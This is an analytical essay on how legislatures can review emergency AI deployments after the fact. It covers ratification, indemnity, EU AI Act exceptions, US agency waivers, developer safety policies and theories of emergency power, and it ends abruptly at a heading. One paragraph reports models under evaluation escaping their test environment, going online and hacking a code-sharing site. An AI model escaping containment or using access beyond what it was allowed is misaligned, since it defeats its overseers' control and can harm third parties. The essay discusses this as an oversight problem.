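# Legislative review of emergency AI deployments after the fact

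## Emergency AI deployment and what a legislature can do afterwards

In an emergency AI deployment, a government or company facing an urgent threat uses an AI system before finishing the checks that the law or its own rules require. The legislature often learns of it only afterwards. It can then make the deployment lawful, protect the people who acted, decide whether the deployment continues, or investigate what happened. Legislatures used all of these powers long before AI, after wars, rebellions and economic crises.

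The stakes of emergency deployment are highest for high-risk AI, whose failure or misuse could do grave harm, and for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Some legal systems allow emergency deployment. *Recital 130* of the EU's AI Act, for example, states that authorities could let unassessed systems onto the market for exceptional reasons such as public security.

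### What counts as an emergency deployment

Without the urgent threat, the same act is an ordinary early release. A company that cuts its safety tests short to beat a competitor has skipped a check, but commercial pressure is not an emergency, so the usual penalties are appropriate. A developer skips a check in this sense only if a rule requires it. In early August 2026, the US government introduced a voluntary pre-release security review for advanced models, but its parameters are unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. A developer can decline that review without breaking the law.

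In an emergency withdrawal, by contrast, someone urgently orders or decides to take a system out of use. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill two members of the US House introduced in July 2026, would let the Homeland Security secretary order large developers to slow, suspend or shut down a model, for instance after unintended AI conduct had caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. The June 2026 suspension of two Claude models was also a withdrawal, and four House members wrote to the commerce secretary to ask for its legal basis, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Withdrawals can be unlawful and expensive, but a legislature that disapproves of one can usually restore access, whereas it can't count on being able to undo a deployment.

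When a system escapes by accident during testing, nobody has decided to deploy it. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had escaped their test environment, got online and hacked into the code-sharing site Hugging Face, as The Straits Times reported. Legislators can inquire into such an event and write rules on liability, but they have no decision to approve or reverse. The distinction between accident and deployment is less clear if a developer learns of the escape and chooses to let the system keep running because it is useful.

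### Ministers and developers

A legislature controls a minister and a company by different means. It can control ministers and presidents directly because they act under powers that a constitution or a statute gives them, and they spend money that the legislature votes. Under the War Powers Resolution, a US president who sends forces into hostilities without authorisation must notify Congress within 48 hours and withdraw them within 60 or 90 days unless Congress authorises the deployment. The law professor Ashley Deeks has proposed a similar statute for AI in the military and intelligence agencies, in an argument that Homeland Security News Wire summarised as *Regulate National Security AI Like Covert Action*.

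A developer needs no grant of power to switch on its own model, and its money comes from customers and investors, so legislators have to control it through general law, such as audits, licences, liability and fines. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a pending US bill, the Frontier Act, that would require audits of AI developers. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience. Congress would create this power, but the secretary would decide when to use it. This arrangement is weak when government and developer act together, because the official who could suspend the company's work may sit in the same cabinet as the minister who asked for it.

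In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, Cullen O'Keefe (2026) proposes civil and criminal penalties for federal employees who wilfully deploy a prohibited system and for vendors who wilfully help them.

### Ratification and indemnity

Ratification is a legislative act that gives an earlier unauthorised act the legal force it lacked. In India, for example, farm prices collapsed in the United Provinces in 1931, and the provincial government ordered rent reductions. It later conceded in a communiqué that no existing law covered the orders. Landlords sued for the full rent, the Allahabad High Court held that the orders had no legal effect, and in 1938 the provincial legislature passed an act to regularise them. The landlords then challenged that act in *United Provinces v. Mt. Atiqa Begum And Others* (1940), where Chief Justice Gwyer of the Federal Court set out this history.

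Indemnity is narrower. It shields people from liability for unlawful acts already done, but the acts stay unlawful. If the legislature had only indemnified the officials in the rent case, the tenants would still have owed the full rent.

The same gap appeared in Britain after the First World War, when the House of Lords, as the final court, held that the government had collected about £18 million in payments without statutory authority. The deadline for claims set by the Indemnity Act of 1920 had passed, so the payers might never have recovered their money. But the Crown still had no legal authority to keep it, as a speaker told the Commons in the 1924 debate on the *War Charges Validity (No. 2) Bill* (Hansard), which was meant to provide that authority.

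Legislatures often combine the two. After the Irish civil war, the *Indemnity Act, 1923* (Irish Statute Book) restricted lawsuits over acts done in suppressing the rebellion, validated the sentences of military tribunals and provided for a review of those sentences. The *Indemnity Act, 1924* covered acts from the earlier struggle for independence and added compensation for certain classes of people. Many indemnities are more routine. A list in Hansard (1974) includes British ministers who had failed to lay regulations before Parliament properly.

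Ratification can also benefit private parties, such as a company that supplies the system. The U.S. Supreme Court found "nothing novel or extraordinary" in statutes that cure defective contracts, and noted that such statutes had validated previously illegal transactions.

### Confirmation votes and inquiries

A confirmation vote decides whether an emergency measure already in force may continue. Under Canada's *Emergencies Act*, the government can declare a public welfare emergency that takes effect the same day. A minister must then put a motion to confirm the declaration, with the reasons for it, before each House of Parliament within seven sitting days. If either House votes the motion down, the declaration ends that day, but the vote does not apply retroactively to what officials have already done.

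Under a stricter rule, lapse by default, the measure ends unless the legislature votes to keep it. In October 2026 the Cato Institute published a proposal for US states under which a governor's declaration of an AI emergency would lapse unless the legislature "ratifies" it within a short window, such as 14 days. The word "ratifies" is confusing here because the declaration would be lawful from the start. The legislature would be holding a confirmation vote, which would decide only whether the declaration continues.

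An inquiry establishes what happened and why. In Canada, the government must open one within sixty days after an emergency ends, and the report must reach both Houses within 360 days. The government declared an emergency on February 14, 2022 in response to blockades of highways and border crossings, and revoked it after nine days. The inquiry commission gave its judgement months later. According to the government's summary in the Attorney General of Canada's *Memorandum of Argument* (2026), a filing by one party in a court case, the commission concluded that the facts had met the threshold for using the act.

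Advance authorisation reverses this order. O'Keefe would have Congress ban AI by default in designated government uses, possibly including criminal investigations, prosecutions and domestic military deployments. To get an exception, the president would submit a detailed proposal with the system's safeguards and test results, and Congress would pass ordinary legislation for that one deployment. O'Keefe wants this most where "after-the-fact remedies are limited". His argument is strong for systems that agencies plan over months, but much weaker for responding to an attack already under way, because ordinary legislation takes longer than the attack. He would also let Congress preapprove some classes of systems by statute, which might cover an emergency tool, but only if somebody had foreseen the emergency.

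### Four jobs

A legislature may want to stop a measure, repair its effects, hold people to account or improve the next decision. None of the four responses achieves all of these aims.

| Response | Stop the measure | Repair its effects | Hold people to account | Improve the next decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification | No | Settles contracts, payments and legal status; undoes no physical harm | Only through the debate and any conditions | Only through conditions |
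| Indemnity | No | Only with compensation attached | Removes lawsuits | Only through conditions |
| Confirmation vote | Yes, from the vote onwards | No | Forces ministers to give reasons | A little, through those reasons |
| Inquiry | No | Can recommend compensation | Establishes who did what; courts and voters do the rest | Yes, this is its main use |

Much of the legislature's power over people who have already acted comes from its freedom to refuse ratification or indemnity. Orders it doesn't ratify stay void, and officials it doesn't indemnify have to defend themselves in court. Ratification and indemnity look weak in the table because it lists only what happens when the legislature grants them.

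### An invented example: the grid

In this hypothetical case, an attack begins to shut down electricity grids on day 0. Six hours later, a minister and a company put a frontier model into the grid control rooms. Nobody has assessed the model, though the law requires an assessment before deployment. The attack ends on day 3. Legislators hear of the deployment on day 10 and vote on day 30.

In variant A, the company can switch the model off everywhere. In variant B, someone has copied the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and the company cannot get the copy back. Anyone with the copy and enough computing power can run the model without the company.

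The setting is plausible. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order for a government-wide effort to strengthen cybersecurity with advanced AI, including a voluntary framework for working with frontier developers (Akin Gump, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, 2026). In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Alan Rozenshtein (2025) describes a faster hypothetical case. A foreign AI probes the control systems of the power grid on the US eastern seaboard, and a military AI responds with malware under standing instructions. The operation ends in about three minutes, and congressional leaders learn of it from CNN. By contrast, six hours leaves a person time to decide, so the law may still influence the decision.

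The rules described above would give the legislature quite different chances to act. Notice within 48 hours, as the War Powers Resolution requires, would arrive while the attack was still going on. If Cato's 14-day limit ran from the start of the deployment, legislators who first heard of the deployment on day 10 would have four days to study it before it lapsed. A vote on day 30 to end the deployment would still stop the model in variant A, but in variant B it would bind only the minister and the company.

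### Four premises of control after the fact

No vote on day 30 can change what the minister did on day 0. For later review to control such decisions at all, four things have to be true:

1. The legislature learns of the act.
2. It can judge the act.
3. It can attach a consequence that matters.
4. The actor expects this beforehand.

The first three follow a standard definition of accountability. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Expectation has to be added because the minister decides at hour six, before the legislature votes, so the vote can influence the decision only through the minister's guess about its outcome.

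It is hard for a legislature to learn of an act that is secret. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) examined six national oversight bodies and found at most one that could lawfully receive notice of a particular autonomous cyber operation within 72 hours of its authorisation. That one was the US congressional intelligence committees, and only for operations under intelligence law, not military ones. Britain's committee may consider a particular operation only if it and the prime minister are satisfied that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation. Australia's may not review particular operations at all. Malik, Nayak and colleagues based the count on their own reading of the statutes, which they checked only against three runs of a language model, and they describe the German and French readings as open to dispute. The notice they propose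 would not help with the grid, since it covers offensive operations and excludes purely defensive tools.

A legislature needs more than notice of an emergency deployment to judge it. Rozenshtein borrows Deeks's phrase "double black box" to describe the difficulty of reviewing an AI system that even its designers cannot fully explain and that is also covered by official secrecy. In the grid case, legislators would still have a problem even with security clearances. The attack ended on day 3 while the model was running, and they have to work out whether the model ended it or it would have ended anyway. O'Keefe would give Congress its own AI research office, with cleared staff and secure computing. This would help with the technical record, but it may not settle what would have happened without the model.

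Whether a consequence matters depends on what the legislature can still decide. In variant A, it can end the deployment. In variant B, it can only penalise the people and the company involved, through dismissals, damages, fines and lost contracts, and a minister who has since left office may not care much about these penalties.

Gwyer wrote in his 1940 judgment that legislatures are "usually prepared to grant a government absolution" if they are satisfied that the emergency was grave, that the government acted in good faith and that the measures were reasonable. An official can apply that test six hours into an emergency, and it might make a reckless one hesitate. But an official who thinks absolution is nearly automatic has little to fear from the legislature. Gwyer also warned that someone may sue before the legislature grants indemnity, as the rent case shows. The company's lawyers have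 to weigh that risk too before they allow the model to be used in the control rooms.

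## Rules that let high-risk AI be used first and approved later

The minister in the grid example would not need ratification or indemnity if a law already permitted urgent use before approval. The EU has such a law, US agencies can waive some of their own checks, and AI developers have written exceptions into their safety policies. Under almost all of these rules, a regulator, a judge or a senior official gives the approval, and legislators do not vote on the individual case.

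### The EU's emergency exceptions

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment before selling the system or putting it into service. The provider must show that the system meets the act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and testing. The emergency exceptions are in *Article 46*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The ordinary exception requires permission before use. A national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules in an EU country, can authorise a specific system before its assessment is complete. It must first receive a justified request based on exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural assets. The authorisation covers one country and lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues. Two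 neighbouring countries with connected electricity grids would therefore need two authorisations to use the same model in their control rooms. For AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, only the emergency exceptions in the product's own legislation apply.

In an urgent situation, police and civil protection authorities can start using a high-risk AI system without permission, provided they request it "during or after the use without undue delay". The narrower grounds here are exceptional reasons of public security, or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. Danger to infrastructure is not a separate ground, although a blackout that cuts off hospitals would threaten lives. A company can't use this exception on its own account, and neither can a minister unless the ministry counts as a civil protection authority.

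Article 46 relaxes the approval procedure, but whichever exception applies, the market surveillance authority may grant the authorisation only if it concludes that the system complies with the act's requirements. That is a serious obstacle in an emergency, because the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires testing before the system goes into service, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. If nobody tested the grid model in this way, then on a strict reading the authority would have to refuse, however well the model had worked. The authority might read the requirement more loosely, since the strict reading makes the urgent exception useless for the systems that most need it.

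The usual procedure can be easier for a company than the emergency one. Of the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, according to a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. Providers of the other listed systems do their own assessments. Once a company finishes its assessment, it can deploy without a regulator's agreement, but if it wants to deploy before then, it needs the regulator to find that the system complies. This gives companies a reason to rush the assessment instead of applying for an exception.

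### Refusal, objection and silence

If the authority refuses approval after an urgent deployment, the police or civil protection authority must stop using the system immediately and discard all its results and outputs. Police can discard a list of suspects fairly easily, but a grid operator can't discard an instruction that opened a circuit breaker on day 0. In variant B, the refusal also has no effect on the copied weights.

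Before the Commission adds a use to the high-risk list, the act requires it to consider how easily people could correct or reverse the outcomes. The Commission may not count harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. Article 46 contains no such test for deciding whether an authority may deploy a system before requesting approval.

The duty to discard outputs also makes a later inquiry harder, because the outputs may be the best record of whether the model ended the attack. Article 46 has no exception for preserving evidence. The authority could argue that system logs are not "outputs" and keep them, but the article leaves this unclear.

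When the market surveillance authority grants an authorisation, it must inform the European Commission and the other member states, though it can leave out sensitive operational data from police work. They have 15 calendar days to object. If nobody does, EU law treats the authorisation as justified, which is roughly the opposite of lapse by default. If a member state objects, or the Commission sees a breach of EU law, the Commission consults the country and the companies involved and then decides. If it decides against the authorisation, the national authority must withdraw it. The consultations have no fixed deadline, and nothing in the article suspends the authorisation while they go on.

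Under Article 46, the authority has to report only the authorisations it grants. If police run a high-risk system for two weeks and the authority then refuses permission, the article doesn't require anyone to tell the Commission, the other member states or a parliament, even though legislators would most want to hear about such cases.

An authorisation can also come to count as justified before a legislature votes. In the grid example, suppose a civil protection authority starts using the model on day 0, requests authorisation on day 1 and receives it on day 5, and the Commission and the other member states learn of it the same day. If nobody objects, the authorisation counts as justified from day 20, ten days before the legislators vote. The legislators could probably still tell their own government to stop using the model. Banning the company from supplying it to others would be legally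 riskier because, according to the act's first recital, the law prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless the act explicitly authorises them to.

### Urgent use of live face recognition

The EU has a stricter rule for real-time remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a street with a police watch list. The act bans police from using it in public spaces, though Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists three narrow exceptions. These exceptions are available only in countries that have adopted detailed national rules for them, and a country may choose stricter rules or none. This is the only EU emergency rule that gives national lawmakers a clear role, but they exercise it before the emergency.

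Under Article 5(3), police need prior authorisation for each use from a judge or from an independent authority whose decisions are binding. In urgent cases they may start first, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the judge or authority rejects the request, they must stop at once and delete all data, results and outputs.

The judge has to decide whether the use is necessary and proportionate, based on objective evidence or clear indications, and whether police have limited it to the time, area and people strictly necessary. This is easier to decide quickly than the question in Article 46, because a judge can assess what the police knew when they switched the system on, while a market surveillance authority has to decide whether the system itself meets technical requirements. Urgency lets police postpone registering the biometric system in an EU database, but the act makes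 no similar exception for the required assessment of its impact on fundamental rights. Police also can't base a decision with adverse legal effects on the system's output alone.

The 24-hour limit applies to the request, not the judge's answer, so a slow court could leave police using the system for days unless national law sets its own limit.

Legislators would learn more about these uses than about urgent deployments under Article 46. Police must notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use. Those authorities report the number and results of authorisation decisions to the Commission each year, and the Commission publishes annual reports based on aggregated data. A parliament could learn from these figures whether judges often refuse authorisation, but only late and without any information about individual cases.

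In the grid example, Article 5(3) would matter only if police also used live face recognition, for instance to look for people who had broken into a substation.

### What already applies in the EU

The AI Act applies in stages. *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, but the chapter on prohibited practices, which includes Article 5(3), has applied since 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by citing late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up the responsible authorities.

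The delay covers only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk AI, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and users. Article 46 is in the fifth section, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. For Annex III systems, the duties it relaxes take effect sixteen months after the exception did. If the grid attack happened in an EU country today, the minister and the company would not need Article 46, because the AI Act doesn't yet oblige the provider to assess the system.

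Article 46 concerns high-risk AI systems and doesn't release a developer from its duties for the general-purpose model underneath. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, those duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026.

The late start also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system that goes into service before the new date stays outside the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If one unit lawfully qualifies for this grace period, later units of the same type and model do too, as long as the design stays the same. A model that a government installed in a hurry in November 2027 could therefore run in public control rooms for more than two and a half years without a conformity assessment. A private utility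 might keep an unchanged system for longer. Frontier developers revise their models often, and those revisions could end the grace period. A utility therefore has a reason to refuse them, even when they would make the model safer.

From December 2027 the grid model would probably be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because Annex III includes safety components used in the supply of electricity. Under the Omnibus's revised definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A model that can open and close switches seems to meet this definition. But a recital of the act excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity, so a model that only searched the network for intruders might not qualify.

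A national authority would handle the case. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of many systems that developers build on their own models, but it leaves critical infrastructure to national authorities.

A government could also argue that the AI Act doesn't apply, because the act excludes military and national security uses. The Commission's guidelines emphasise a narrow reading of the exclusions, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, but a government could easily describe a foreign attack on the electricity supply as a matter of national security. If that argument succeeded, the duties to seek authorisation, inform other countries and discard outputs would not apply, and only national law would govern the use.

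### Waivers in US agencies

The main US rule for civilian agencies is memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the president's office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The memorandum (AGORA, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, 2025) requires agencies to follow minimum practices, including testing before deployment, when they use "high-impact" AI. According to ML Strategies (2025), this category includes AI whose output is the basis for decisions about civil rights, access to services such as housing and credit, or human health and safety. Agencies had 365 days from April 3, 2025 to document that they complied, so these duties already apply.

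An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. The officer must find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. An ongoing attack could plausibly meet the second condition. Without a waiver, the agency must safely stop using the noncompliant part of the system.

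This waiver is quick to get because no one outside the agency has to agree to it. But the officer who grants it must also promote AI adoption in the agency. The memorandum calls for an independent review of high-impact uses before the agency accepts their risks. This may partly offset the influence of that duty, though the waiver might cover the review too.

Agencies must track their waivers, report them to OMB and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Congress can therefore find out about a waiver, hold hearings and cut the agency's funding, but it has no vote on the waiver itself. Congress also did not write the underlying rule, which is a memorandum that replaced an earlier one from 2024. A president who disliked its checks could have OMB replace it again.

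In the grid case, whether the memorandum applied would depend largely on who ran the model. The memorandum covers AI that agencies develop, use or acquire, or that others use on their behalf. A federal agency would probably need a waiver if it or its contractor ran the model in the control rooms, but the memorandum might not apply if a private utility switched the model on after a call from a cabinet secretary. The memorandum also excludes AI in national security systems, so Congress has no published waivers to read for the most sensitive federal uses.

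The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 version, requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that senior review in cases of urgent military need, so the department controls both the review and the waiver.

Congress's defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 requires periodic reports to the defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports can reveal a pattern of hasty approvals, but a committee that reads about a weapon months after its first use can't influence that use. Directive 3000.09 would not help with the grid, because it excludes autonomous cyber capabilities.

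### Exceptions in developers' own policies

AI developers also write rules for themselves. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, linked the training and release of more capable models to specific safety measures, with an exception for an extreme emergency. Anthropic could envisage loosening its restrictions substantially if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. It would do so only in consultation with governments.

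That clause is no longer in force, and later exceptions were mostly about competitors. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework had a similar clause that applied if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind made its adoption of the protocols partly dependent on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

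These later clauses don't cover emergency deployments, because a rival's release creates no urgent need for the company's model. The 2023 clause comes closest to covering the grid case, but it concerned a reckless AI developer and a global catastrophe. A company would have to interpret it very broadly to justify helping one country respond to an attack on its electricity supply.

A company can also change its policy whenever it likes. If it deploys a model in breach of its own framework, this matters to a legislature mainly where a law makes the framework binding or punishes false statements about it. Legislators can't ratify or reject a departure from a private rule, but they can require developers to report it, so they would at least know that a company had skipped a check in an emergency.

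The table compares the rules and applies each one to the grid example. The row on developers describes the policy versions from 2023 to 2025 discussed above.

| Rule | Who acts | Who reviews | Deadline | Effect of refusal | Legislature's role | Grid example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 46, with prior permission | Anyone covered by the authorisation | National market surveillance authority; Commission if there is an objection | Permission before use; 15 days for objections | No early deployment | None | From December 2027, but only if the authority decides within six hours |
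| AI Act, Article 46, urgent use | Police or civil protection authority | Same as above | Request without undue delay; 15 days for objections | Stop at once; discard results and outputs | None | From December 2027, if a civil protection authority acts and the model is high-risk |
| AI Act, Article 5(3) | Police | Judge or independent authority | Request within 24 hours | Stop at once; delete data, results and outputs | Sets national rules in advance; can read annual figures | No, unless police also use live face recognition |
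| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agency | The agency's own chief AI officer | No deadline for outside approval | Comply or stop using the system | Can read published waivers; controls funding | Yes, if an agency or its contractor runs the model outside a national security system |
| Directive 3000.09 | Military | Deputy secretary of defense | Waiver before skipping the review | Normal senior review | Receives periodic reports | No, because cyber capabilities are excluded |
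| Developers' policies | Developer | Developer | None set from outside | No outside body can refuse | None, unless a law makes the policy binding | Unlikely |

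## Theories of emergency power and the legislature's place in each

Each of these exceptions covers a situation that somebody foresaw. If the grid minister's case fits none of them, the minister must either leave the model off or break the law by using it. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for more than three centuries about what an official may do in that position. They disagree about whether the act is lawful and who may judge it, and therefore about what a legislature is doing when it votes weeks later.

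### Locke's prerogative

John Locke defended a ruler's power to act before the legislature does in his *Second Treatise of Government*, in a chapter reprinted in Teaching American History's *Second Treatise Chapters 13-15* (1690). He called this power prerogative and defined it as "the power of doing public good without a rule". A ruler may use it where no law applies, and sometimes against the law. Locke's example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading, even though the law protects the house. He argued that rulers need this power because legislatures don't sit all the time, they have too many members to act quickly, and nobody can write laws in advance for every accident.

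Locke thought an emergency act could break the written law and still be rightful, because written law must sometimes give way to a more basic duty to preserve the members of society. The people judge the act by whether it tends to their good or their harm. They usually acquiesce, so the legislature doesn't have to vote.

If the people object, their position is weaker. Locke wrote that there can be "no judge on earth" between a ruler and a legislature that depends on the ruler to call it into session. The people can then only "appeal to Heaven", which in practice means resisting by force. This applies only to legislatures that the ruler can keep from meeting. In the previous chapter, Locke wrote that a legislature can take back the power to execute the laws, punish those who misused it, and replace an executive who has no share in making law. A modern parliament that sets its own calendar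 and can dismiss ministers is therefore a judge on earth in Locke's sense. It can also limit the prerogative by statute, and Locke denied that this would take anything that was rightfully the ruler's.

### The Roman dictatorship and Rossiter's conditions

The Roman Republic authorized emergency action in advance. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the two consuls, the chief executives for the year, appoint a dictator with vast military and police powers. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes the limits on the office. A consul could not appoint himself, so neither consul had much reason to exaggerate the danger. The dictator's term lasted at most six months and could not be renewed. He depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. About ninety dictators served over three hundred years, and none stayed past the limit. Sulla and Caesar later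 won civil wars and took the title without the six-month limit.

In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter called it an "inescapable truth" that no government can survive if it rules out dictatorship when the nation's life is at stake. He set eleven conditions for using emergency powers. The people who will hold the powers should not decide when those powers begin or end. The government must set out how the powers will end when it first invokes them. It should act under legal authority, do no more than the crisis requires and remain answerable for every action. No measure should be permanent in its character or its effects, and afterwards the country should return as fully as possible to its earlier state.

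In this scheme, the legislature or another body outside the executive matters most when the emergency begins and when it ends. A later vote can end the emergency, but it can't correct flaws in how it began.

Rossiter's conditions are advice that governments can ignore. In an article also titled *Constitutional Dictatorship*, Levinson and Balkin define such a dictatorship as a power to make and apply binding decisions "unhindered by timely legal checks". They find elements of it in the modern US presidency. Many American statutes let the president both decide when an emergency begins and use the resulting powers, so they lack the most important Roman safeguard.

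### Schmitt and the power to decide

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi Party, denied that legal rules could control a real emergency. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception", he wrote in *Political Theology* (1922). He argued that legal rules make sense only in a normal situation, and that nobody can describe every emergency in advance. In his view, a constitution can at most name the person who will act, and that person decides both whether there is an emergency and what to do about it.

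On this view, a legislature's later vote matters only if the legislature can make the executive obey it. In July 1930, for example, the Reichstag, the German parliament, used its constitutional right to demand that President Hindenburg withdraw emergency decrees on the budget. He dissolved the Reichstag the same day and soon issued the decrees again.

The episode supports Schmitt's theory as a description of what a determined executive can do, but it doesn't show that Hindenburg was entitled to do it. It also depended on the president's power to dissolve parliament. A constitution that forbids dissolution during an emergency makes the same manoeuvre much harder.

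### Gross's argument for open illegality

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the law professor Oren Gross agreed with Schmitt that general rules can't anticipate every extreme case, but he rejected Schmitt's conclusion that no norm applies to chaos. In his extra-legal measures model, officials may break the law in a very grave emergency if they openly admit it and submit to the public's judgment. The act stays unlawful, however necessary it was. Gross had wars, rebellions and terrorist attacks in mind, and he set aside economic crises and natural disasters.

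Gross's main example is a suspect who has hidden a bomb in a shopping mall. The police are certain that only torture will reveal where it is. Gross would keep the absolute ban on torture, but he expects the police to break it. He treats what the police should do in practice as a separate question from whether any of their choices avoids serious wrong. The public might believe that torture saved thousands of people and still punish the officers. In Locke's theory, an act that serves the public good needs no further forgiveness. Gross thinks this standard is too low for both officials and citizens.

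His case can be set out in six steps. He states the first three as premises, and the model needs the other three to work.

1. Emergencies call for extraordinary responses.
2. Constitutional arguments have not greatly restrained governments in emergencies.
3. Emergency measures will probably seep into ordinary law and stay there.
4. Officials who break the law will admit it.
5. The public or its representatives will judge them, and might refuse to approve.
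6. The law itself has not changed, so the act sets no legal precedent.

Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, accepts that emergencies call for extraordinary responses but doubts that they have to be illegal. In his view, terrorist attacks on established democracies cause panic without threatening the state's existence, and a well-designed emergency law can deal with them. His example of legal restraint under pressure is the Cold War, when American communists had links to a nuclear superpower, yet no president took them out of the ordinary criminal courts by calling them "enemy combatants". The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule dispute the premise that emergency measures stay in the law, arguing in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that governments have often dropped such measures once the danger passed.

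#### Officials may not disclose

An official who admits to a crime risks prosecution, so many will prefer to say nothing. Even Thomas Jefferson, whom Gross treats as a forerunner, didn't fully meet the standard. He believed that the Louisiana Purchase of 1803 exceeded the federal government's constitutional powers, but he said so in a private letter and not in public. An official who will break one law to save the country may also conclude that saving it requires secrecy. Gross concedes in a footnote that nothing in the model rules this out.

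He replies that ratification requires disclosure. If the public rejects the act or never decides, the official can still be sued or prosecuted. This gives the official a good reason to confess if the secret is likely to come out, but a poor one in covert operations, where most of the oversight bodies studied by Malik and colleagues could not lawfully receive prompt notice. The grid minister would find secrecy harder, because the company's engineers and the control-room staff would also know.

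#### The public may approve too readily

Gross cites the legal scholar Henry Monaghan, who thought the political process would almost always support popular presidential conduct, even at the expense of an individual or a minority. Gross also reports that when courts held US officials personally liable for violating constitutional rights, the government had become practically certain to pay the damages. The threat of punishment won't make officials hesitate if they can count on forgiveness.

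Gross answers that an official must act before knowing what the public will decide. The more important the value the official violates, the less certain approval becomes. Having to give reasons afterwards also discourages acts the official could not defend. Merely knowing that an act is illegal should restrain people in a country that respects its constitution. Approval need not remove every consequence either, since victims may still receive compensation.

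His best historical example is George Little, an American naval captain. Congress had authorised the seizure of ships sailing to French ports, but President Adams's order also covered ships coming from them. Little seized a Danish-flagged ship that had left a French port. In 1804 the Supreme Court held him liable for damages despite the president's order, and in 1807 Congress reimbursed him. General Andrew Jackson paid a $1,000 fine in 1815 for ignoring a court order in New Orleans, and Congress repaid it with interest 29 years later.

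Both men faced real uncertainty, which supports Gross. But both got their money back, so their cases are better evidence that a legislature can be slow to forgive than that it will refuse to.

Gross sets no limit on what the public may ratify. He accepts that the public could approve acts that undermine the constitution, but argues that no constitution can protect liberty if citizens have stopped caring about it.

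#### Precedents accumulate

Gross's argument about precedent draws on *Korematsu v. United States*, the 1944 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Justice Robert Jackson pointed out in dissent that a military order usually ends with the emergency, but a judgment approving it lies about "like a loaded weapon" for later officials to use. The Court did not repudiate *Korematsu* until 2018. Gross concludes that courts should call an emergency act illegal and leave the legislature to forgive it.

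But officials can cite illegal acts as precedent too. Locke warned that bad rulers would justify their conduct by pointing to what good rulers had done without legal authority. Ackerman fears that once officials treat lawlessness as a virtue, they may stir up further panic and make arbitrary rule permanent. He calls Gross's alternatives "legally normalized oppression or a lawless police state". A ratifying statute can also become a model for the next one.

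Gross accepts that illegal acts may set political precedents, but argues that they can't become legal precedents without informed public participation. This reply is awkward for him because he criticises other theorists for what he calls the assumption of separation, which *Misguided Response* describes as the belief that counterterrorism measures can be kept separate from ordinary law. He admits that his own model also relies on this assumption, but expects to rely on it less because fear of punishment should make illegal acts rare. His answer on precedent therefore depends on how readily the public approves illegal acts afterwards. If it forgives too easily, officials will break the law more often and political precedents will accumulate.

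#### What ratification does

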